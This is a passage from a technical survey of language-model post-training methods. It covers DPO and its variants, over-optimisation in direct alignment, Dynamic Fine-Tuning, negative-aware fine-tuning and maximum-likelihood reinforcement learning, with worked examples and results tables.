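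The remaining assumption is that the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges. It cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three scores satisfy all three inequalities. It also merges judges who disagree. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices cannot reveal what the separate groups of judges want; that takes rankings of three or more answers. But RLHF normally fits its reward model with the same formula, so it shares these failures with DPO. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy whenever some reward function minimises the reward-model loss, whether or not that function describes people correctly.

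That condition fails when each pair is judged only once, which is common. The recorded winner has then won every time, and no finite difference in reward can fit that exactly. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and approaches its minimum only as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Training a separate reward model on the same data also pushes its scores too far apart, but developers can clip or normalise them, and the KL penalty then still limits the policy.

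### IPO, SLiC, KTO and the comparison of variants

Several variants change only the function applied to the margin u. DPO uses −log σ(u), which always rewards a larger margin. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses (u − 1)², which penalises margins above or below 1, so the model has a finite target even when one answer always wins. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − u), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. β controls how far the model moves to reach a given margin. At a margin of 1, the odds of C against A have grown by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, with β = 0.1, but only 2.7 with β = 1. *KTO* (2024) drops the pairs and learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. It draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

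Many papers reported that their own variant was best. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight variants under one procedure, including DPO and IPO but not SLiC or KTO. The team started every method from the same fine-tuned model and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and the eighth had 87.2%. With the same small model, no method clearly won on general instructions either.

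With an 8-billion-parameter model, however, the four pairwise methods did better than the four pointwise ones. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, as in DPO, while a pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the pairwise methods scored 19.0 to 21.5 and the pointwise ones 13.5 to 17.3, compared with 2.6 before preference training. Mistral 7B showed the same split. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which doesn't improve the ranking.

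So the choice among pairwise losses seems to matter little. The result also complicates attempts to fix likelihood displacement. Cal-DPO, which Lambert lists as a remedy, gives each answer its own target so that the loss penalizes a drop in the preferred answer's likelihood. But it is a pointwise method, and it scored 15.2, compared with 19.0 for DPO.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

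In RLHF, reward over-optimisation happens when the policy finds outputs that the reward model overrates. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the 2023 paper left open whether the problem would appear in another form. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this with DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each combination of method and model size. A smaller β gives the policy a larger KL budget. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones at four checkpoints during a single pass through the data and again at the end.

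For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Runs with large budgets often peaked after only a quarter of the data and got worse from there as the KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and deteriorated almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. The curves fit a formula that earlier work had found for RLHF,

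R = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

and a and b are constants fitted to each setting. In RLHF, R is a score from a trusted reward model, and here it is GPT-4's win rate. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about equally well, so the hump is better established than the exact formula.

Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline. Length was a possible cause because people often prefer longer answers and DPO exaggerates this preference. A developer also cannot easily detect the decline from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the quality of the summaries had almost no relation to the loss or to how often the implicit reward ranked pairs correctly. Finding the peak requires generating text from the checkpoints and judging it.

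The comparisons constrain the implicit reward only on the answers they contain, which are a tiny fraction of all possible text. The reward it assigns to other text is a by-product of the fit. Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example with three answers and two judgements that disagree about which of the first two is better. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. This includes a policy that splits all its probability between them and one that gives nearly all of it to the third answer, which nobody judged. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

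An RLHF reward model can have equally bad values on unseen text, but the policy has to sample that text before it can exploit the error. In DPO, the implicit reward and the policy are the same network, so an error in one is immediately an error in the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a change in where the proxy appears. The policy still departs from what people want wherever the fitted preferences do, but there is no separate reward model to inspect.

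### Online DPO and current training recipes

Online DPO addresses the missing coverage by collecting comparisons during training. The current model writes two answers to a prompt, a judge (usually another language model or a reward model) picks one, and the model takes a DPO step on the pair before writing more. If B had risen to 0.8 unnoticed, most new pairs would now contain it, and the judge could reject it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, the KL-penalised optimum is a stationary point of online DPO, meaning that the average update there is zero. However, online DPO again requires sampling during training, and the policy can again exploit a learned judge's mistakes on new text.

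It is also very close to a policy gradient. Given one right and one wrong answer to a prompt, GRPO assigns them advantages of +1 and −1. While the model still equals the reference, DPO's gradient on the same pair has the same direction. Later steps differ because DPO gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Ordinary DPO on pairs sampled from the reference model starts with the same step, but its data grows stale as the model changes. Experiments on how much fresh data matters come later.

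DPO spread quickly because it made preference training cheap. Lambert traces its popularity to Zephyr-β in October 2023, after people discovered that it needed unusually low learning rates, and Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B followed. The judge is now more often a strong language model than a person. The method remained in several published recipes of 2025, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, summarises:

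| Model | Date | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | On reasoning text, after SFT |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | On reasoning text, after SFT |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO on partly fresh data, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Combined with a pointwise loss in one offline stage |

Olmo 3's data included pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than which model wrote either answer. Lambert, who worked with these methods on Olmo 3, thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one. He thinks it helps most after SFT on text from many different teacher models, and that laboratories with enough engineers usually get better peak performance from other methods. The leading laboratories publish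 too little about their training for outsiders to check this, but the open recipes are consistent with it, since they use DPO as one inexpensive stage among several.

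## Dynamic Fine-Tuning: imitation read as reinforcement learning

DPO derives a supervised loss from a reinforcement learning objective. Wu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction when they proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) in 2025. They rewrote ordinary SFT on demonstrations as reinforcement learning, found what they considered a fault in the implied reward, and changed the loss to remove it.

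### The SFT gradient as a policy gradient

Suppose the dataset contains one demonstration, y*, for the prompt x. SFT moves the parameters along ∇log π_θ(y*|x). One can write this as a sum over all possible answers in which only y* counts, then multiply and divide each term by π_θ(y|x). The sum becomes an average over the model's own samples:

∇log π_θ(y*|x) = E[1[y = y*] · (1/π_θ(y|x)) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from π_θ(·|x).

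The term 1[y = y*] equals 1 if the sampled answer matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is therefore a policy gradient with exact match as its reward and an extra weight of 1/π_θ(y|x).

In the three-answer example with B as the demonstration, the model samples B 30% of the time and the weight is 1/0.3. These two factors cancel, leaving the SFT gradient of (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2). A policy gradient with the same reward but without the weight would be 0.3 times as large. If the model gave B a probability of 0.0001, the SFT gradient would be 10,000 times as large as the policy gradient.

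Wu and colleagues attribute much of SFT's weaker generalisation to this weight. It is larger for demonstrations to which the model assigns lower probability, so they argue that training overfits to rare wordings.

### Weighting each token by its probability

The fix is to multiply the loss by the model's probability, which cancels the weight. Doing this for whole answers fails in practice, because even an answer of 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a total probability of about 0.00003. DFT therefore weights each token separately:

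L_DFT(θ) = −E[Σ_t sg(p_t) log p_t],

where p_t is the probability the model gives to the demonstration's t-th token after the earlier ones. The "stop-gradient" sg means that the trainer treats the weight as a constant when differentiating. Since p ∇log p = ∇p, the gradient of each term is simply −∇p_t. DFT maximises the probability of each demonstrated token, whereas SFT maximises its logarithm.

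The upward push on the demonstrated token's own logit is 1 − p under SFT and p(1 − p) under DFT:

| Token's probability | Weight 1/p | SFT push | DFT push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

SFT pushes a token with probability 0.01 about ten times as hard as one with probability 0.9. DFT pushes the 0.01 token only about one-ninth as hard as the 0.9 token.

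### Results on mathematics, code and facts

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested each model on five sets of problems, some at olympiad level, and averaged the results over 16 sampled answers.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
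| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

On the smaller Qwen model, DFT beat SFT at all four learning rates tested, so a poorly chosen learning rate for SFT doesn't explain the gap. The quality of the demonstrations explains part of it. When Wu and colleagues trained that model on checked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, SFT reached 29.2 and DFT 38.2. Part of the gain may also come from testing at temperature 1, which favours a model that concentrates its probability on its most likely tokens, as DFT encourages it to do.

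DFT also helped with code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2 before training, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT. But on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, accuracy was 31.2% before training, 36.6% after SFT and 30.1% after DFT. A fact the model has not learned is made up of tokens to which it assigns low probability, and DFT barely trains on those.

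### Drift and the KL anchor

The weights also change during training. A token that becomes more probable gets more weight, which makes it more probable still, so DFT can end up learning from a shrinking part of the data. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions and found that DFT moved the model much further from its starting point than SFT did. Average accuracy on three medical tests was 31.4% before training. After training on 10,000 questions, it was 33.4% with SFT and 29.2% with DFT. After training on 100,000, it was 35.7% with SFT and 38.1% with DFT.

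Their remedy, Anchored SFT (ASFT), adds a penalty of λ KL(π_base‖π_θ) to the DFT loss, where π_base is the model before training. ASFT reached 42.0% with 10,000 questions and 40.0% with 100,000. SFT with the same kind of penalty reached only 31.0% and 31.9%, so the penalty alone does not explain ASFT's results. In mathematics, ASFT scored higher than DFT with 10,000 and 100,000 examples but slightly lower with 30,000.

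*Success Can Still Fail* (Ng and Dodgson, 2026) gives an example of the anchor's effect on a single prediction. The demonstrated word is "table", to which the base and current models both assign 10% probability. The base model gave "shelf" 70% and "floor" 20%, but training has reversed these to 20% and 70%. DFT changes the logits of "table", "shelf" and "floor" by +0.09, −0.02 and −0.07. An anchor with λ = 0.1 adds 0.1 × (base probability − current probability), or 0, +0.05 and −0.05. Together they raise the logit of "shelf" by 0.03, although DFT alone would lower it.

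The anchor makes a larger difference when a model trains on its own successes for many rounds. Ng and Dodgson had a 7-billion-parameter model delete disposable files without harming protected ones. In each round, they trained a new adapter on the original model, using successful attempts from up to three recent rounds and a fixed set of rehearsal examples. By round 6, the success rate was 61.5% with ASFT, 22.2% with DFT and about 3% with SFT, whether or not SFT included a KL penalty. ASFT reached 92.3% by round 10. New models trained with ASFT on the data from the DFT runs succeeded 66.8% of the time, so that data was still useful.

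### Importance weights, clipping and added rewards

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, consider data made by sampling answers from a reference policy and keeping only the good ones. SFT on such data maximises a lower bound on expected reward, the same bound that underlies reward-weighted regression. To tighten this bound, their importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) weights each answer by q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where q is a slightly older copy of the model being trained.

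The iw-SFT paper gives an example with two levers, one that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. If the reference policy pulls each equally often, a third of the successes come from the worse lever, so SFT learns to pull it a third of the time and succeeds 83% of the time. With importance weights, the odds of pulling the better lever double each time the model refits the data and updates q, and the success rate approaches 100% without new samples. For long answers, the product of many token ratios can become extreme, so iw-SFT clips the ratios and the overall weight. A model trained with iw-SFT scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, outperforming one trained with SFT on the same data.

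DFT's weight resembles iw-SFT's without the denominator. At the first step, the model still equals the reference policy, so all of iw-SFT's weights are 1 and it begins as ordinary SFT, while DFT already favours likely tokens. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, DFT had the higher average on four of the five models, and iw-SFT led on the largest Qwen model by 39.6 to 37.2. iw-SFT needs a reference model in memory, and the true reference policy is unknown when people wrote the answers.

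In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) borrow PPO's clipping instead. They treat every demonstrated token as having an advantage of 1 and stop training on a token once its probability is 28% higher than in a recent copy of the model. The copy is updated during training, so the clipping limits how fast the model learns more than how much it eventually learns. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this version scored 47.0 on mathematics, compared with 48.0 for SFT and 38.0 before training. On tests of other abilities, it scored 61.3, compared with 57.9 for SFT and 59.9 before training. Most of the difference from SFT came from instruction following, where SFT dropped from 73.9 to 54.4 and the clipped version only to 73.0. They state that the method is not policy-gradient reinforcement learning and describe the clipped ratio mainly as a regulariser.

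*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Group Fine-Tuning, which starts from the same diagnosis as DFT but adds rewards. For each problem it collects eight answers, with one demonstration, three from a larger model and four from the model itself. It scores them and computes GRPO-style advantages, so wrong answers get negative weight. Tokens below a probability threshold get DFT's weight, and the rest get SFT's. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on the MATH problems was 67.2% for SFT, 70.4% for DFT, 73.3% for GRPO and 77.3% for GFT. Without the larger model's answers, GFT still reached 74.8%. On DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, however, GFT scored 44.8%, below both SFT and DFT.

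### What the rewriting explains

The rewriting works for any likelihood gradient. If q is the distribution that produced the data, the average of ∇log π over q equals the average of (q/π) ∇log π over the model's own samples. Training an image classifier on labelled photographs therefore also involves an exact-match reward and a weight of 1/π, and so does pretraining a language model. Pretraining generalises well, so this weight alone cannot explain why SFT generalises badly.

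Gan and colleagues argue that the weight causes gradients to explode, but this does not follow either. Under SFT, the gradient on the demonstrated token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, because ∇p shrinks along with p. The weight would make the estimate very noisy if a trainer had to wait for the model to sample the demonstration by chance, but SFT avoids this noise by taking the demonstration directly from the dataset. That leaves the tenfold difference in emphasis between unlikely and likely tokens, which one can see from the ordinary loss.

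The "reward" also contains no information beyond the data. If B is the demonstration, C gets a reward of 0, whereas a program that checks answers would reward both. Wu and colleagues compare DFT's reward of 1 for every demonstration to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but DFT can't reward a correct answer that is missing from its dataset. GFT can, because it scores new answers.

Several teams have written SFT as reinforcement learning, and each found a different fault in it. Wu and colleagues blame the weight 1/π, while Qin and Springenberg blame a loose bound. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, show that SFT learns an implicit reward, as DPO does, but that the KL term drops out of the gradient. They recommend a lower learning rate, which in the best case raised the win rate on general instructions from 15.6% to 21.5%. *Tapered Off-Policy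 REINFORCE* (2025) treats SFT as the case where every reward is +1, and attributes SFT's limited progress between rounds of sampling to the lack of negative examples. The algebra is sound in each case, but it does not establish which feature causes the poor results.

### Whether the gains need reinforcement learning

One of Wu and colleagues' experiments counts against their diagnosis. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and trained the model on the correct ones. At the start of training, SFT on a model's own correct answers already follows the direction of the policy gradient, so DFT had nothing to correct. Yet DFT scored 35.4, compared with 24.0 for SFT and 32.0 for GRPO. In the three-answer example, if each answer is a single token, the policy gradient raises the logits of B and C in a ratio of 1.5 to 1, while DFT raises them in a ratio of about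 3.6 to 1. DFT therefore moves away from the policy gradient here, by favouring answers that were already likely.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested the reweighting without the reinforcement learning argument. They kept the ordinary SFT loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2.

| Model | SFT | SFT without unlikely tokens | Maximising p, as in DFT |
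|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

Skipping unlikely tokens gave nearly all of DFT's gain, and a larger gain than DFT's on the last model, even though the remaining tokens kept their 1/π weight. Li and colleagues also tried maximising other powers of p. Only the first power cancels 1/π exactly, but accuracy on mathematics stayed about the same up to the tenth power. *PriFT* (2026) lists later methods that adjust the weights further, for example based on how uncertain the model is about the next token.

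Whether reweighting helps depends on how much the model already knows. Before training, the models gave the tokens of mathematics solutions an average probability of about 0.8, those of medical reasoning about 0.5, and those of puzzles involving letters drawn in text characters 0.01. Maximising p beat SFT on mathematics and roughly tied with it on medicine. On the puzzles, SFT brought Qwen2.5-7B to 35.2% exact answers, while maximising p left it at 0%. This fits an explanation that Wu and colleagues also suggest, that unlikely tokens are often noise when the subject is familiar. When the subject is unfamiliar, the model needs to learn those tokens.

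Defenders can reply that the reinforcement learning reading is useful even if it isn't the only explanation. Wu and colleagues present it "solely as a theoretical lens", and it led them to a one-line change with large gains. Zhu and colleagues used the same framework to explain DFT's drift and to motivate the anchor. Under this reading, DFT's objective is the expected number of demonstrated tokens the model would match if it sampled each one after the correct preceding text. If demonstrations continue a sentence one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, SFT trains the model to reproduce those proportions, while DFT trains it to choose the first every time. As with a policy gradient, the model also learns slowly under DFT from anything it rarely produces, which is consistent with DFT's failures on facts and puzzles. Li and colleagues predict the same failures from the shape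 of the loss alone, and a developer can check for this risk before training by measuring the average probability the model gives the dataset's tokens.

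## Likelihood training on right and wrong answers: NFT and MaxRL

DFT learns only from answers chosen as worth imitating. When a program can check answers, a model can generate its own training data, but many of its answers will be wrong. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers, while GRPO gives them negative weight. Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) trains on both right and wrong answers with a likelihood loss. Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) keeps the usual sampling loop but maximises the logarithm of the pass rate.

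### Learning from wrong answers by likelihood

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, start from the fact that every sampled answer is either right or wrong. The model that generated the samples, π_old, is therefore a mixture of its success-conditioned distribution π⁺ and the matching distribution π⁻ over its wrong answers:

π_old = p π⁺ + (1 − p) π⁻,

where p is the pass rate. In the three-answer example with only A wrong, p is 0.5, π⁺ is (0, 0.6, 0.4) and π⁻ is (1, 0, 0). Half of each adds up to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the original model.

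NFT trains a model π_θ towards π⁺. Ordinary SFT does this for the right answers. For the wrong ones, NFT puts π_θ in place of π⁺ and rearranges the identity to define an implicit negative policy:

π_θ⁻ = (π_old − p π_θ) / (1 − p).

Training then maximises the likelihood of the wrong answers under π_θ⁻. Since π_old and p are fixed, this likelihood can rise only if the wrong answers become less probable under π_θ. For A, the implicit probability is (0.5 − 0.5 π_θ(A)) / 0.5, or 1 − π_θ(A). It starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 when the model never gives A. Like DPO's implicit reward, π_θ⁻ requires no second network.

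The loss is −log R for a right answer and −log[(1 − pR)/(1 − p)] for a wrong one, where R is the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x). Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, wrong answers alone could bring the model to π⁺, provided the implicit negative policy remains a proper distribution. A model that always answers B also minimises the wrong-answer loss in the example, but the implicit negative policy would then give B a probability of −0.4. The loss on right answers is lowest when B and C have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which rules out that solution.

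### The match with GRPO

On freshly sampled answers, R equals 1, and the gradient of the loss gives each right answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of −p/(1 − p). NFT also multiplies these weights by a prompt weight. When the prompt weight is √((1 − p)/p), the products equal GRPO's advantages for a 0/1 reward. In the three-answer example, both methods give +1 to right answers and −1 to wrong ones. If only one answer in ten is right, both give +3 to that answer and −1/3 to each wrong one. A prompt weight of 1 − p reproduces Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

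The two methods differ once the model has moved away from the one that produced the samples. GRPO stops training on a token when its probability passes the clipping limit, while NFT changes the token's weight gradually. Suppose p is 0.5 and the probability of a token in a wrong answer has halved. GRPO no longer trains on that token, but NFT still gives it two-thirds of its initial weight.

NFT also needs some clipping, because the logarithm is undefined if 1 − pR falls to zero or below. This happens when, for example, p is 0.9 and a wrong token becomes 20% more likely. A floor under (1 − pR)/(1 − p) prevents it. Chen and colleagues found that a floor near zero penalised mistakes too heavily and lowered accuracy, so they set it to 1, which means a wrong token never gets more than its initial weight. Their practical loss also treats each token separately while using the pass rate of the whole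 prompt. This is an approximation, because the chance of success changes over the course of an answer.

"Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning" trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics questions and averaged accuracy over six tests. It compared NFT with other methods, including DAPO, a refined version of GRPO.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
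|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT on fresh right answers | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO on fresh pairs | 48.9 | not tested |
| GRPO | 49.5 | not tested |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Training on right answers alone gave nearly 80% of NFT's improvement on the larger model. The rest is hard to explain, because removing the wrong answers doesn't change the average direction of the first update. In the three-answer example, right and wrong answers contribute equally to that update. Including wrong answers may help by reducing noise in small batches, changing the balance between prompts, or affecting later updates on the same samples. Entropy fell during training on right answers only and rose with NFT and DAPO, which fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that wrong answers help keep a model exploring.

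Chen and colleagues call NFT supervised learning and conclude that self-improvement is not exclusive to reinforcement learning. Their equivalence result also supports a more modest reading, that NFT is the same kind of training as GRPO even though its update is derived from likelihood. Both methods sample from the current model, check the answers and repeat, and with the same samples and weights they make the same first update.

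### DiffusionNFT

Computing the probability of an image under a diffusion model is expensive, so NFT's loss does not carry over directly. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, replace likelihood with the regression that trains these models in the first place. They generate several images per prompt and rescale each reward to a number r between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the image counts as good. They then add noise to the finished image and minimise

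r ‖v_θ⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v_θ⁻ − v‖².

Here v is the target velocity that ordinary training would use for that noisy image. The two predictions are v_θ⁺ = v_old + β(v_θ − v_old) and v_θ⁻ = v_old − β(v_θ − v_old), which lie on opposite sides of the old model's prediction. Fitting v_θ⁺ to a good image pulls the trained model towards it, and fitting v_θ⁻ to a bad image pushes the model away from it. Unlike DRaFT, the method needs no gradient from the reward, and it stores only the finished images, not the whole denoising sequence.

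On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps. FlowGRPO, which applies GRPO to the denoising steps, reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 training steps. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as FlowGRPO.

Negative examples seem to matter more here than for text, because training on the good images alone made the model collapse. This is puzzling, since good and bad images should push in the same direction, as right and wrong answers do above. *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to a mismatch between the velocity a model uses when generating and the ideal velocity implied by the images it generates. If g is the useful direction, e is the mismatch, and q is the average r of the images consistent with a given noisy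 image, the good branch pushes along g + qe and the bad branch along g − (1 − q)e. Their sum is 2g + (2q − 1)e, so the mismatch cancels only where q is one half.

The leftover error helps explain why DiffusionNFT also collapses when fully on-policy. It instead samples from a slowly updated average of recent models, and the averaging schedule needs tuning for each task. Wan and colleagues kept those older samples but removed the loss's pull towards the older model. Training still collapsed, so the stability comes from the pull and not from the older samples. Their method, DiffusionART, computes one reward-improving direction per prompt and applies it to the noisy images the model visited. On a 13-billion-parameter video model, it reached DiffusionNFT's late-stage reward in one-twelfth of the GPU hours.

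### The pass rate and its logarithm

NFT arrives at GRPO's update from a likelihood loss. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, ask what likelihood training would aim for if success itself were the observation. With a 0/1 reward, reinforcement learning maximises the average pass rate p over prompts. Maximum likelihood would maximise the average of log p, whose gradient is

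∇log p = ∇p / p.

This is the same factor of 1/p that separates SFT on right answers from the policy gradient. It is 2 in the three-answer example and 100 at a pass rate of 0.01. For a single prompt, the factor changes only the step size. When many prompts share the same parameters, it shifts training towards the hard ones.

A Taylor series connects the two objectives:

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

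The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent answers are all wrong. One minus this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. Differentiating each term gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms reward a model for being able to solve a problem in several attempts, which matters most when p is small. Since ∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p, the first N terms add up to

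[1 − (1 − p)^N] / p · ∇p.

### Dividing by the number of successes

Suppose the trainer samples N answers and K of them are right. With a 0/1 reward, REINFORCE adds up ∇log π over the right answers and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and makes no update if K is zero.

If at least one answer is right, the right answers are samples from the success-conditioned distribution, over which the average of ∇log π is ∇p/p. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the estimator's expected value is the product of the two, which is exactly the sum of the first N terms above. Drawing more samples therefore brings MaxRL's objective closer to log p, whereas for REINFORCE it only reduces noise. SFT on one randomly chosen right answer per prompt has the same average first gradient, but with more noise.

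In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline, so each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by that mean. GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead. With one right answer in ten, MaxRL gives it +9 and each wrong answer −1, compared with +3 and −1/3 under GRPO. The average gradient of every such method is ∇p multiplied by a weight that depends on the pass rate:

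| Objective | Weight on ∇p | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | [1 − (1 − p)^16]/p | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO emphasises very easy prompts as strongly as very hard ones. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this is partly why reinforcement learning often improves single attempts but lowers pass@k for large k.

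### Experiments with MaxRL

Image classification allows a direct test because one can also compute the exact likelihood gradient. Tajwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, giving a reward of 1 when a sampled label was correct. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low initial pass rate, even with many samples per image. MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training when it had enough samples.

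They next trained a model of about 3 million parameters on a million mazes, using between 4 and 128 attempts per maze. RLOO, a form of REINFORCE, did worse with 128 attempts than MaxRL did with 4, and GRPO did worse with 128 than MaxRL did with 16.

When data was scarce, MaxRL improved more slowly at first. On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, a 360-million-parameter model trained with GRPO or RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook both methods at about 30 passes and kept improving until training ended at 50. With MaxRL, the model's pass@k also stayed above its starting value for much of the run, while GRPO and RLOO lowered it sharply.

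The largest runs used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 answers per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts in four tests. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the original model's. MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO models to reach the same chance of at least one right answer. This gain assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the right answer, which is realistic for a proof or a program with good tests. A user who reads a single answer benefits only from the smaller improvement in single attempts.

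### Other functions of the pass rate

A few months before MaxRL, Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that many algorithms for 0/1 rewards maximise the average of some increasing function h(p). For REINFORCE, h(p) is p; for averaging over the right answers, it is close to log p; and for GRPO, it is close to 2 arcsin √p, whose derivative is the GRPO weight in the table. Davis and Recht also give a recipe for choosing sample weights to approximate almost any smooth h.

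The same analysis helps explain why Chen and colleagues found that NFT did worse without a prompt weight than with either of the two weightings that favour harder questions. Without the weight, NFT's average gradient is ∇p/(1 − p), which is 100 times ∇p at a pass rate of 0.99 and barely more than ∇p at 0.01. It therefore favours easier questions, the reverse of MaxRL's emphasis.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p. With a single question, every increasing h gives the same optimization problem. With many questions and a flexible enough model, every increasing h has the same optimum, a model that is always right. Davis and Recht compare choosing h to choosing between hinge loss and log loss in classification, where the better option varies by task. MaxRL's results are consistent with this, since real models stop well short of the optimum and Davis and Recht allow that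 h may affect the path of training. But MaxRL's experiments show that the path can matter a great deal when successes are rare.

Davis and Recht also question the name "maximum likelihood", since log p is the likelihood of an observed answer only when the question has a single correct answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) studies a similar case, in which the dataset supplies one reference answer per question. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability, or the log-probability, that it then gives to the reference answer. On mathematics, log-probability matched or beat a 0/1 reward. On long free-form answers, plain probability was so close to zero that the model learned nothing, while log-probability matched SFT. But it did so only after the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, so the reinforcement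 learning added little there.

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, treats the logarithm as one of a family of objectives that weight ∇p by p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives reinforcement learning, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values emphasise hard prompts even more. When one of 16 answers is right, reinforcement learning multiplies the gradient from that answer by 1/16, MaxRL by 1, and γ = 2 by 8.5. Relying so heavily on one lucky sample makes the update noisy. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on this noise, on how easily each prompt's pass rate changes, and on whether developers care about success in one attempt or across several. The argument rests on theory and stylised examples, without training runs, but it gives good reason not to assume that γ = 1 is always optimal.

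### Graded rewards

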